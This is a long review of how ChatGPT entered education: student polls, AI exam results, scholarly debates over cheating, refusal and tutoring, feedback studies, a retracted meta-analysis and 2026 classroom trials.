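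Of the 1,000 students polled, 46 percent had heard of ChatGPT, and 64 percent of those, or 29.4 percent of the total, had used it to help with a written assignment. "Help" could mean anything from a list of ideas to the entire essay. Three-quarters of the users called it cheating, but most of them chose "somewhat" over "definitely". The company polled a convenience sample, meaning students it could easily reach, so nobody can calculate how much the results might differ from those for all students.

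About 60 percent of the users also said they used ChatGPT for at least half of their written assignments, a result that deserved more suspicion than it got. The chatbot had been out for seven weeks, including the winter holidays, so for many students "half" may have meant one or two assignments.

Morning Brew's *ChatGPT not a hit on college campuses...yet* reports different results from a poll of 520 college students by the research firm Generation Lab. Forty percent had never heard of ChatGPT, and 52 percent of those who had heard of it had never used it. That leaves about 29 percent who had used it for anything, and more than half of them used it "almost never". The most common purpose was fun. Both polls can be right only if nearly everyone who had tried ChatGPT had also used it for written homework, which seems unlikely.

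The most useful early poll asked how much of the work the software did. *Half of College Students Say Using AI on Schoolwork Is Cheating* (Welding, 2023) describes a March survey of 1,000 students for the website BestColleges, which found that 22 percent had used AI tools on assignments or exams. Of those users, half did most of the assignment themselves, 30 percent used AI for most of it, and 17 percent handed in AI work without any edits. That last group was about 4 percent of all the students surveyed, so a newspaper could have used the survey to report either that figure or the 22 percent who had used AI at all.

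Only 31 percent of the students in that survey said their instructors, course materials or honour codes prohibited AI tools, so many of the users may not have broken an explicit rule.

The 30 percent figure turned up again later in 2023, when Intelligent.com and SurveyMonkey questioned 1,223 undergraduate and graduate students about the past academic year, as Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported. Taken at face value, the two results would mean that ChatGPT gained almost no new student users during the months when it became famous. The polls covered different groups of students, so they cannot show a trend. Among younger pupils, half of those aged 12 to 18 said that summer that they had never used it, according to Prothero (2023), in *More Teachers Are Embracing ChatGPT. Students?*

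All these polls relied on students to report their own conduct, and some would have kept quiet about cheating. Researchers later produced better estimates. The early polls do support the conclusion that a sizeable minority of students were trying the tools on coursework by the spring, and that handing in a whole generated essay was much rarer.

### ChatGPT passes its exams

In January 2023, work at two American universities led to a different kind of headline about ChatGPT. Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton business school, gave ChatGPT questions from the final exam of his operations management course. *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?* (Terwiesch, 2023) gives it a B to B-minus overall.

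Terwiesch chose the five questions himself and graded the answers knowing they were ChatGPT's. Three answers got an A+. On a question about a cranberry plant, ChatGPT named the right bottleneck but calculated that the receiving station could handle 300 barrels an hour, when the correct answer was 2,812.5. Terwiesch gave that a C at best, and a B-minus after a hint. The answer to a question about waiting times went from about a C to a B after a hint and a second try. The overall grade didn't depend on the hints, since the unaided answers would average about 3.2 on the usual four-point scale, slightly better than a B.

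The test could not show that ChatGPT would earn a Wharton MBA, which takes many courses. It also didn't show much about essays, since four of the questions required calculations and the fifth was multiple choice. Press reports muddled Terwiesch's view of how students should use ChatGPT. He thought they should use it to prepare for class, but wrote that he would "explicitly ban" it from homework and the final exam in his foundation courses. The headline of the Poets&Quants article *ChatGPT Just Passed This Wharton Professor's Final Exam* adds that he "won't ban the AI tool", although in the interview below it he forbids it for exams and graded homework.

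The law school test was more careful. Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, ran ChatGPT on four real final exams at the University of Minnesota, with 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions. One of the four professors generated the answers with standard prompts. The other three graded them mixed in with their students' papers, without being told which were ChatGPT's. The tax exam was entirely multiple choice, so it needed no blind grading.

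| Course | ChatGPT's grade | Place in class |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | C− | 75th of 75 |

The average was a C+. "Passed" is accurate, but professors at Minnesota rarely give a D or an F, so ChatGPT could come last in Torts and still pass. A student with such grades would go on academic probation. The essays had clean grammar and clear organisation and usually stated the law correctly. But they often failed to apply it to the facts, and one identified only one of five issues in a constitutional law problem. The grading was meant to be blind, but Choi told Business Insider that at least two of the graders guessed correctly which exams were ChatGPT's, because the grammar was perfect and the answers were repetitive.

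The story reached NBC's evening news, and only some headlines qualified the result. Among those that the University of Minnesota Law School collected in *NBC Nightly News Quotes Paper by Profs. Choi, Hickman, Monahan and Schwarcz* (2023), some mentioned the C+ or used the word "mediocre", while others said only that a bot had passed. Engadget's *ChatGPT (barely) passed graduate business and law exams* put the qualification in brackets.

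In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass to practise. Martínez (2023), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, disputed the comparison, which was with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. Tech Brew (2024) reports that GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile overall and about the 48th on the essays when compared with a July group. The researchers who had first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* The score itself needed no revision and was high enough to pass in every state that uses the exam.

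The poor law school grades soon went out of date. At the University of Maryland, where professors graded AI answers on the same curve as their students', GPT-4-turbo would have received between a B+ and a D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s and nothing below a B, as The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reports. The professors tried again in 2026 with GPT-5.5, which did about as well as o3, according to the ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*

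## How scholars described the tools, from 2023 on

Academics began publishing papers about ChatGPT within weeks of its release, before anyone could have studied a class using it for a full term. Most of these papers were forecasts based on research into older software and the authors' own experiments with the chatbot. The authors largely agreed that ChatGPT wrote well, made things up and would be hard to keep out of coursework, but they disagreed about what teachers should do with it. Some later critics thought teachers should not use it at all.

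### Benefits with safeguards

*ChatGPT for good?*, by 23 researchers from three German universities, made one of the most detailed early cases for the tools. Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues suggest grammar corrections for primary pupils, practice questions for teenagers, and summaries and outlines for university students. Teachers could get lesson plans, personalised feedback for their pupils and partly automated marking. The paper also lists safeguards for each risk it covers, from copyright and bias to energy use. The researchers warn that effortless answers could "amplify laziness" and weaken critical thinking. They recommend that pupils use the software to explore different perspectives, check its output against books and practise solving problems.

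Hardly any of the evidence in Kasneci and colleagues' review concerned ChatGPT itself. They reviewed studies of earlier language models, most of which tested whether the software could do a particular job, such as writing quiz questions that experts liked. In one study, automated feedback cut the time staff spent grading large courses by up to 85 percent. One experiment tested learners' skills. Trainee teachers who received feedback adapted to their answers justified their diagnoses of pupils' learning difficulties better than trainees who received standard feedback. In another study, GPT-3 was much worse than humans at helping a student in conversation. Kasneci and colleagues conclude that language models can only assist and "cannot replace the teacher", which fits these results.

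The safeguards had less evidence to support them than the benefits did. Telling pupils to check a chatbot's answer against a book is sensible, but the researchers cite no study in which pupils did so. They also recommend outlines because these help university students to "organize their thoughts for writing", although Emig and others had argued that students organise their thoughts by writing.

The Technical University of Munich's press release, *Position paper on ChatGPT outlines opportunities for schools and universities* (2023), was bolder than the paper. It acknowledged that teacher training and better protections from the software companies would take some time, but advised all teachers to try the tools with their students in the meantime.

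### Threats to assessment

*Chatting and Cheating*, by the Plymouth academics Cotton, Cotton and Shipway, at first reads like a dull but competent paper on ChatGPT and academic honesty. In a discussion section after the conclusion, the three disclose that ChatGPT wrote all the preceding text except the subheadings and references. They had given it prompts such as "Could GPT-3 be used for plagiarism?" and arranged the answers in roughly the order it suggested.

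The stunt is effective, but it needed more human work than first appears. ChatGPT's references were all plausible but fictional, so the academics replaced them with real ones. A student would have to read some of the literature to do the same, or else hand in an essay full of false sources that a careful marker could catch.

The published paper also contains some of ChatGPT's mistakes, including a 2021 date for ChatGPT's introduction and advice to lecturers that chatbots cannot produce original work, so a machine-written essay will probably be very similar to existing sources. But plagiarism checkers had already rated Sharples's GPT-3 essay as almost entirely original. Bad advice like this can spread when it appears in an academic journal. Kasneci and colleagues credit Cotton and colleagues with "several strategies" for detecting machine-written work, but ChatGPT wrote the list of strategies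 in that paper.

In the part of the paper they wrote themselves, Cotton and colleagues argue that ChatGPT extends contract cheating to students who could not afford an essay mill or who would not regard using AI as cheating. They present little data of their own. Two of the five Google searches most closely associated with ChatGPT included the word "plagiarism", and a detector correctly separated ten student essays from ChatGPT's essays on the same subjects. They call on universities to rethink their assignments.

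Harte and Khaleel (2023), in *Keep calm and carry on*, reply that ChatGPT has little effect on academic integrity because students could already hire ghostwriters. They conclude that colleges should design assessments as carefully as before. They underrate the drop in price. An assignment that students can evade only by paying a ghostwriter is a weaker test than an exam, but much better than one everyone can evade for free.

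In January 2023 Jürgen Rudolph, Samson Tan and Shannon Tan published a paper whose title asked whether ChatGPT was a "bullshit spewer" or the end of traditional assessments in higher education. It could be both if traditional assessments reward bullshit, as O'Shea and Warner believed. Rudolph and his colleagues advised universities to change their assessments and teach with the software instead of relying on policing. In *Don't Be Sorry, Just Declare It*, Cao (2025) used Harry Frankfurt's theory of bullshit to call ChatGPT the "master bullshit artist of our time", but still let students use it under a set of principles.

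Ahmed Tlili and colleagues conveyed the mixed mood in the title of their 2023 case study, *What if the devil is my guardian angel*. They analysed tweets, interviewed users and had educators try ChatGPT. They found public discussion generally positive, but their own tests raised concerns about cheating, accuracy and privacy. *The global landscape of academic guidelines for generative AI* (2024) describes another analysis of tweets, in which 40 percent were positive, 30 percent negative and 30 percent neutral. People were most negative about ChatGPT's ability to imitate student papers and most positive about the prospect of cheaper education. Both studies recorded the views of people interested enough to post about the chatbot, whose views may differ from those of the average lecturer.

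### Academics in the trade press

Academics also argued about ChatGPT in the magazines and websites that their colleagues read. A 2024 study in the journal Higher Education collected 45 opinion pieces that five such outlets published between mid-December 2022 and the end of February 2023. Inside Higher Ed published 17 of them, The Conversation 12, Times Higher Education nine, University World News five and The Chronicle of Higher Education two.

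The collection is less varied than a reader might expect from its size. Writers based in the United States wrote 25 of the pieces, and John Warner alone wrote four. Most of the rest came from Britain, Canada and Australia, and none came from Asia or Latin America. All five pieces from University World News are dated 24 February, so a ninth of the sample came from one outlet's coverage on a single day.

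Few of the titles call for resistance. Three use "embrace" or "embracing" approvingly, and three more tell readers not to be afraid or say that the writer isn't. The exceptions include "ChatGPT Is a Plague Upon Education" and a piece on how the chatbot "robs students of motivation to write and think for themselves". Titles are only a rough guide, as the two essays in The Atlantic showed, and several of these are questions or jokes. Still, anyone who read only newspaper stories about school bans could have missed how many academics were telling each other to adapt.

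### Labour, bias, corporate power and the purpose of education

Some scholars objected that this debate took technology companies' descriptions of their products for granted. Beetham (2024), in *How not to talk about AI in education*, asked whether universities fail to examine the industry's claims when they discuss AI in its terms. Pedersen (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, studied how hype helped turn ChatGPT's release into a "transformative event" over the following six months.

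The Chronicle of Higher Education reported near-unanimous agreement among its sources that generative AI, software that produces text or images, had crossed "an undefined yet critical threshold". The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 asked how anyone could know that an undefined threshold was critical.

The National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado Boulder, published the most concrete proposal. Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024), in *Time for a Pause*, ask school leaders to stop adopting AI until legislators set up effective public oversight. They want each state to have an independent body that reviews digital products before schools use them. They also want smaller classes, so that teachers feel less pressure to keep pupils quietly occupied with software.

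Williamson and colleagues mainly argue that if a school builds its teaching and administration around products that use large AI models, the companies behind them gain influence over what pupils learn, and the school may be unable to leave without dismantling its own systems. Only a few companies have the data and computing power to run such models, they say, and these companies disclose little about how the models work. Williamson and colleagues also say that research on AI in education has tended to produce ambiguous results and to lack scale and independence.

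The brief's title predicts that AI in schools "will do more harm than good" without oversight, but the evidence for this is incomplete, because a lack of good evidence for benefits does not show that the harms are larger. The brief also treats chatbots together with software that predicts which pupils will fail, and much of its case on privacy and surveillance applies more to the prediction software. One of its examples of "stupid" AI, a factual mistake about a space telescope by Google's Bard in 2023, is now weak evidence about current software. Its argument about control remains relevant, since a more capable product could be harder for a school to give up.

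The two camps differ, for example, on the role of private companies. Kasneci and colleagues worry that schools will be unable to afford language models, and suggest partnerships with private companies that could supply money and expertise. Williamson and colleagues see dependence on private companies as the danger.

Other critics look at how companies make the software. Ismail (2025), in *Don't believe the hype*, argues that AI depends on often exploitative labour and large-scale data extraction. The labour includes labelling and screening the material that models learn from. Driessens and Pischetola, in *Danish university policies on generative AI*, want universities to consider sustainability when deciding whether to use such tools, as they already do for travel and investments. These objections would still apply even if an experiment showed that students wrote better essays with ChatGPT.

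Bias affects the students more directly. If a model has learned mostly from one kind of English, it may edit other kinds out of an essay as an improvement. Kasneci and colleagues also acknowledge bias, but they think more diverse data, monitoring and human oversight can reduce it. Konstantinidis (2025), in *A Metaphor for Rethinking Artificial Intelligence in/and Education*, argues that the biases reflect the society and the schools that produced the data, and that technical corrections will not change either.

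The objection about the purpose of education is closest to the older arguments for writing to learn. Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse (2025) observed how Danish graduate students used chatbots in their academic work and concluded that the tools could be helpful but might reduce reading and writing to superficial information processing. This kind of ethnography can show how students work and what they think they are doing, but not how much less they understand than they would have without a chatbot. Later researchers tried to measure that difference in the laboratory.

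### The case for refusal

In *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, a 2024 online guide, Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes defend teachers who choose not to use text generators or build them into their courses. They regard this choice as a professional judgement by people who study how language and power work, not a result of ignorance or fear of technology.

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues applied a similar argument to universities as a whole in 2025. Their position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, compares AI with tobacco and the combustion engine, which societies also adopted uncritically and came to regret. Guest and her colleagues complain that companies build chatbots into everyday software without asking users, and that universities do not treat rejecting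 AI as a valid position. They argue that universities should counter the industry's marketing and protect critical thinking, expertise and academic freedom.

The comparison with tobacco is loaded, because researchers established tobacco's harm over decades and nobody has evidence of that quality about chatbots in education. The comparison is stronger as a warning that universities should not let an industry judge its own products.

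The usual reply to refusal is that students will use text generators anyway, at home and later at work, and will learn about them from friends and advertisements if teachers don't teach them. David Banks made a version of this argument when he reopened New York's schools to ChatGPT. Some scholars who share much of the critics' suspicion also stop short of refusal. Rudolph, Ismail and Popenici (2024), in *Higher Education's Generative Artificial Intelligence Paradox*, attack the "chatbot mania" in universities but call for "critical AI literacy", which means teaching staff and students to understand the tools and judge when to use them.

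Sano-Franchini and her co-authors answer that teachers can refuse a tool without ignoring it or forbidding students to use it. A class can study how a text generator works, who owns it and whose writing it was trained on without requiring anyone to write an essay with it.

This only partly answers the objection. Fyfe's students discovered that their software invented experts and quotations by having to write with it, and a lecture might have made less of an impression. But knowledge of who controls a product should last longer than skill in prompting it. The number of teachers who refuse also matters, because a student whose writing tutor avoids chatbots can learn about them in another course unless the whole college avoids them.

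*Critiquing AI in Education*, an editorial written by critics of AI in the journal Postdigital Science and Education, raises a different difficulty. By late 2025 newspapers were reporting on AI's environmental impact, labour practices and possible effects on thinking, yet calls for resistance seemed more radical than ever. Universities had meanwhile committed themselves to AI, for example through a 50-million-dollar partnership between OpenAI and a group of elite institutions.

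The editorial suggests that generative AI spread so easily because it suited an education system that already valued convenience and automation. On this view, critics who blame only the technology excuse schools, and may help people who want to ban screens and return to a traditional curriculum. Warner had made a similar point about essay assignments in 2022. The argument is a good reason to examine schools as well as software, but a criticism of ChatGPT is no less true if conservatives also find it useful.

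### Tool, tutor, collaborator or parrot

Scholars' metaphors for text generators often imply who the author is. The question of authorship arises, for example, when a student pastes her history essay into ChatGPT, types "improve this" and accepts most of the changes.

| Metaphor | Who wrote the essay | What the metaphor leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The student | The software chose many of the words |
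| Tutor | The student, with advice | A good tutor would not rewrite the essay |
| Collaborator | The student and the software | The software cannot answer for the result |
| Parrot | Nobody, or the people whose writing the model learned from | The student supplied the draft and the request |

Konstantinidis argues that "tool" makes software seem neutral and under human control, which hides the choices its makers built in. "Tutor", "coach", "assistant" and "partner" imply that it has intentions or sympathy. Such words may also affect budgets, because officials who think they are buying an "intelligent tutor" might spend money on automated grading that could have gone to training teachers. This is plausible, but showing that the metaphor made the difference would take a study of actual spending decisions.

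The parrot comparison comes from a 2021 paper in which the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they combine words according to probability without any reference to meaning. The comparison helps counter talk of machines that think, but it misleads anyone who takes it literally, because a parrot repeats phrases it has heard, while a text generator usually produces sentences that nobody has written before.

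Konstantinidis prefers to call AI a mirror, because it reflects the values and prejudices of the society that made it. But Konstantinidis also says that these technologies actively shape education, which the mirror metaphor does not capture.

Describing ChatGPT as a "collaborator" raises the question of authorship most directly. Cotton and colleagues say they seriously considered listing ChatGPT as an author, since it had drafted much of their paper. They decided against it because ChatGPT could not agree to the submission or take responsibility for the contents. Gretzky Shtoltz nevertheless calls it an "Algorithmic Author" in *The Rise of the Algorithmic Author?*. The essay draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who treated authorship as a role that a society assigns and uses, not just the act of writing the words. On this view, academics are still negotiating ChatGPT's role.

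The rule about responsibility works better for journals than for colleges. A journal needs someone to answer for a paper's accuracy, and the human authors can do that no matter who drafted it. A college can also hold a student responsible for every word of an essay, but it wants to know whether she could have written it, and her willingness to answer for the text does not show that.

### How good was the research?

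The number of academic papers on generative AI in higher education grew more than tenfold within two years of ChatGPT's release, according to the HSE Institute of Education in Moscow. Much of the early work contained little new evidence. *Ethical Implications of ChatGPT in Higher Education* (2023) reviewed 26 papers in English, Chinese and Japanese. Nineteen were general discussions, mostly theoretical or conceptual, that did not focus on any level of education. Only six dealt specifically with universities and colleges, and three of those looked at what staff and students thought.

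In another common type of paper, researchers tested the chatbot themselves. Humble and colleagues, for example, studied ChatGPT's consequences for programming education through six field diaries and 82 of their own exchanges with it. Cotton and colleagues' paper was more theatrical, and the Minnesota law exams were more rigorous. Such tests can show what one version of the software produced when experts prompted it, but they reveal little about what ordinary students do with it or learn from it, and their results date quickly.

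*Generative AI and future education* (Monib, Qazi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 22 publications and found that plagiarism was the most prevalent challenge, closely followed by problems of responsibility and accountability. This ranking reflects how much the publications discuss each challenge. It does not show that plagiarism was common among students, because a publication can discuss a problem without measuring it.

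A larger share of the research has since involved students and teachers, though many of these studies measure opinions of the tools. According to the summary in *From automation to augmentation*, students generally like the personalised support but distrust the accuracy, while staff see the value but worry about assessment and dependency. The paper also cites two systematic reviews that found the literature fast-growing, uneven and largely descriptive. Students' approval is useful to know about, but it doesn't show that they learn from the tools.

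By 2026 researchers also had enough controlled experiments to pool in meta-analyses, which were not available when the position papers of 2023 appeared. Most of the experiments are short, however, and critics worry about the effects of years of use. In its December 2025 evidence review, Ireland's Higher Education Authority (HEA, 2025) still described the research on long-term cognitive effects and on differences between disciplines as young and contested.

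## The tutor and writing coach: hopes and the trials behind them

In April 2023 Sal Khan responded to the headlines about cheating with a TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*. Khan runs Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises. He predicted that AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student on the planet a personal AI tutor. Three years later he admitted that many students had barely used the tutor he built.

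### Khan's talk and the companies behind the hope

Khan demonstrated Khanmigo, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a pupil asks it for the answer to a maths problem, it asks what she thinks the next step is. Teachers can read the conversations.

On writing, Khan said that the AI "doesn't write for you, it writes with you". He gave examples of two quite different kinds of help. In one, pupil and chatbot take turns adding two sentences to a ghost story, much as Sharples had suggested the year before, so the software writes about half of it. In the other, a prototype not yet released, a pupil asks whether her evidence supports her claim. The software highlights a passage that falls short and asks her to explain why, but she writes every sentence herself. Khan expected such coaching to "dramatically accelerate writing", but he had only demonstrations to support this.

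OpenAI helped shape this hopeful account before the public had heard of ChatGPT. According to Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman contacted Khan in the summer of 2022, hoping his organisation could showcase the technology's benefits, and then gave Khan Academy early access to GPT-4. Khan Academy also had its own product, Khanmigo, to promote. Its summary of Khan's talk, *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk*, invites American readers to subscribe to it.

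Organisations with no chatbot to sell were more guarded. In February 2023 the International Baccalaureate, which runs an international school-leaving diploma, said that pupils could quote ChatGPT in their essays if they credited it like any other source. Newspapers reported this citation rule as a welcome for the chatbot. The rule works well for quoted paragraphs but is hard to apply to coaching, because a pupil who has taken an outline or a better verb from ChatGPT has nothing to put in quotation marks.

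UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published guidance that September. It listed one-to-one coaching in language skills as one possible use, but most of its advice was for governments, which it urged to regulate the tools, protect pupils' data and set a minimum age of 13 for users.

The companies later added tutoring features to their main products. Anthropic announced a learning mode for universities in spring 2025. In July, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a "study mode", which asks questions and offers hints before it explains anything in full, and Google released a similar feature called Guided Learning within days. All three companies market their chatbots for use in education. A student can turn study mode off in the middle of an assignment, so it mainly helps students who have already decided to do the work.

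### Bloom's two sigma

Khan based his promise on a 1984 paper by the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations, or "sigmas", above pupils in an ordinary class, so the average tutored pupil did better than about 98 percent of pupils taught the ordinary way. He called this the "2 sigma problem" because no school system could afford a tutor for every child. Khan thought software could now solve it.

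The figure came from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students. Their pupils studied probability or cartography for about three weeks and then took a test on exactly that material. Unlike the ordinary class, the tutored pupils also had regular quizzes and had to correct their mistakes before moving on. Another group had the quizzes and corrections in a normal-sized class, without tutors, and beat the ordinary class by about one sigma. On Bloom's own evidence, as much as half of the gain may have had little to do with tutors.

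Later research puts the benefit much lower. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites meta-analyses of randomised trials in which tutoring programmes raised scores by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on average. The gap is probably due in part to the tests, since scores are easier to raise on three weeks of new material than on a general exam at the end of a year. Large programmes also have trouble finding staff and keeping to a timetable, which probably reduces their effect.

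An effect of 0.3 is still among the largest that researchers have found for anything schools do, and software that delivered it cheaply would be an achievement. It would not turn an average student into an exceptional one, which Khan told his audience a two-sigma effect could do. Bloom's pupils also did not write essays. A tutor in probability can see that an answer is wrong and work back to the mistake, but an essay has many acceptable versions, and a tutor who fixes it may be doing the student's writing.

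### Feedback on drafts

Of the claims about writing, the one about feedback has the best evidence. In 2024, Jacob Steiss and colleagues took 200 sets of comments that trained readers had written on secondary pupils' essays and had ChatGPT comment on the same essays. They scored all 400 sets on whether the comments followed the marking criteria, gave clear directions, were accurate, put the important things first, and had a supportive tone.

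The human readers did better on everything except following the criteria. Steiss and colleagues still thought ChatGPT was good enough for early drafts, or for pupils without a trained reader. This seems fair, because the human feedback in the study was unusually strong. A teacher with as many writing students as Warner had cannot comment on every draft as carefully as a trained reader in a research project.

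Good comments help only if pupils act on them, which Steiss and colleagues did not test. Jennifer Meyer and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 459 upper-secondary pupils who were learning English as a foreign language. Every pupil wrote an argumentative essay and revised it. A randomly chosen group got comments from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and the rest revised without any. The pupils who got comments improved their essays by 0.19 standard deviations more than the others, and their reported motivation was 0.36 standard deviations higher.

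This is a small gain over no feedback, and software scored the essays. The more serious limit is that Meyer and colleagues measured only the revision of one essay. A pupil can improve a draft by accepting a suggestion she doesn't understand, so a coach should be judged by whether she writes a better essay the next time, without help.

Students also have to want feedback. Khan assumed in his demonstration that a student would stop mid-essay to ask whether her evidence supported her claim. At the University of Maryland, researchers sorted the requests that students sent to a chatbot in their courses and found that only 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Nearly three-quarters were for information, explanations or solutions. Much of that use came from science and maths courses, where students have fewer drafts to show, so the share of feedback requests would probably be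 higher in a writing course.

### Second-language and disabled writers

A text generator can help someone writing in a second language as a native-speaking friend might, by supplying the right preposition or a sentence that expresses what the writer meant. Inside Higher Ed published a student's two ungrammatical sentences about nature, which such a tool could have corrected in a moment. Her teacher liked them as they were, but many lecturers would have marked them down.

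Juan Escalante and two colleagues tested the coaching version of this idea in 2023. For six weeks, half of a group of 48 university students of English received comments from GPT-4 and half from a human tutor, and the study found no significant difference in how much their writing improved. The trial was too small to rule out much more than GPT-4 doing far worse than the tutor, though optimists have read the result as a draw. With about 24 students in each group, a trial is more likely to miss than to detect a true difference of half a standard deviation, which is larger than the average benefit of tutoring.

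Steiss and colleagues found that the quality of ChatGPT's comments did not depend on whether the pupil was a native speaker, which counts in its favour. But second-language writers have a particular reason to be careful with it, since AI detectors may flag their work as AI-generated even when they have written every word.

The case for letting disabled students use text generators starts from help that schools already give. A student with dyslexia may use a spellchecker, and one who cannot hold a pen may dictate to a scribe. A tool that turns spoken notes into clean paragraphs looks like the next step, but whether it is depends on what the course is meant to assess, as Anson argued about the biology student's lab report. The tool gives a dyslexic student fair access to a history exam, but a composition course may be meant to teach her to write clean sentences herself.

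Trials of writing help for disabled students are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from maths. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study of Goblins, an AI tutor available to 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Pupils could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish or six other languages, and Goblins seemed to reach some disabled pupils and English learners who are often hard to engage. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils who used it less, but they may have been more motivated to begin with, since use was not randomly assigned. Speech could also help reluctant writers, but that would need testing.

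### The blank page

Khan said his eight-year-old son, who had never much liked writing, was "addicted" to the story game. Many teachers have met a student who has plenty to say but can't get started, and a machine that offers a first idea is an obvious remedy.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser ran the best-known experiment on whether ideas from AI improve writing in 2024. They asked 293 people online to write a very short story, either alone or with the option of asking GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Readers who did not know which writers had used GPT-4 judged the stories written with its ideas to be more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. The stories written with GPT-4's ideas were also more like one another.

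So a text generator can help people get started, at least in fiction. The participants were not students, and nobody asked them to write a second story without help. Essays are harder because the opening idea of an argument is usually its claim. If Emig was right that writers find out what they think by composing, a student who takes her claim from ChatGPT skips some of that thinking, even if it would have felt like being stuck. But a student who asks for five possible claims and spends an hour rejecting four may learn more than she would have alone.

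A student using a chatbot also starts with an empty text box, and one who doesn't know what to write may not know what to ask. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Chalkbeat that "Students aren’t great at asking questions well".

### How a large average came and went

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China published a meta-analysis of 51 studies, which GovTech describes as covering research from November 2022 to February 2025. They put ChatGPT's effect on learning performance at 0.867 standard deviations and recommended using it broadly at various grade levels. For about a year, supporters of ChatGPT in education could cite a figure that seemed to settle whether it helps students learn.

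If that figure were right, the average student with ChatGPT would outscore about 81 percent of students without it. The benefit would be nearly three times that of human tutoring, which should have made readers suspicious.

A meta-analysis converts each study's result into standard deviations and averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average reflects any flaws in the studies and any mistakes researchers make in copying out their numbers. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reported numerous copying mistakes in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis. The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026. In the *Retraction Note*, the editor credits Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic with first raising the concerns, says that discrepancies in the meta-analysis had undermined confidence in its conclusions, and adds that Wang and Fan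 had not responded to correspondence about the retraction.

By then many people had cited the article as evidence that chatbots work. Ben Williamson, who co-wrote the American brief that called for a pause on AI in schools, thought it had been too early for a meta-analysis anyway, only two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026).

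In *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues raise a deeper objection that copying the numbers correctly would not have answered. They argue that many of the studies pooled in another favourable meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues, compare two kinds of teaching that differ in more than the software, so nobody can say what caused the result.

Suppose one class spends six weeks getting ChatGPT's comments on their drafts, and has to revise every draft and explain the changes. A second class gets lectures on essay structure. If the first class writes better essays at the end, the cause could be ChatGPT, but it could equally be the revising, the explaining, or the extra practice. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, the second class would have to revise and explain just as much, with comments from another source. If the first class could still use ChatGPT on the final essay, its better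 essays would not show that the students had learned anything.

The objection dates back at least to 1983, when the psychologist Richard Clark compared teaching media to the lorry that delivers groceries, which does not change anyone's nutrition. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies in both meta-analyses to check whether the ChatGPT classes and the comparison classes had been taught in the same way. The title suggests that differences in teaching confounded the results.

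A head teacher might reply that schools adopt whole packages, and that one that works is worth having whichever part of it helps. That is reasonable if the package is free, but if the revising caused the improvement in the invented example, the school could have had the same benefit without paying for the chatbot.

### Three randomised trials

In 2026 three teams published results from large trials in real classrooms. Google and Fab AI tested Google's chatbot, Gemini, in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in a trial that Khan Academy did not help design. Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a chatbot that their own university had built, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

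| Trial | Who took part | What the comparison group had | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Ordinary maths lessons | Maths scores up 0.26 after eight weeks |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | The usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Maths scores up 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year |
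| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 students of 30 instructors | The same or similar courses without the chatbot | Final grades down 0.37 between sections of the same course |

In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers planned each lesson, introduced its aims, put pupils in pairs to use Gemini on a shared device, and led a discussion afterwards. Nearly 70 percent of the pupils reached the 12 hours of use that Google had asked for. Three-quarters of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, and 2 percent gave direct solutions. An outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

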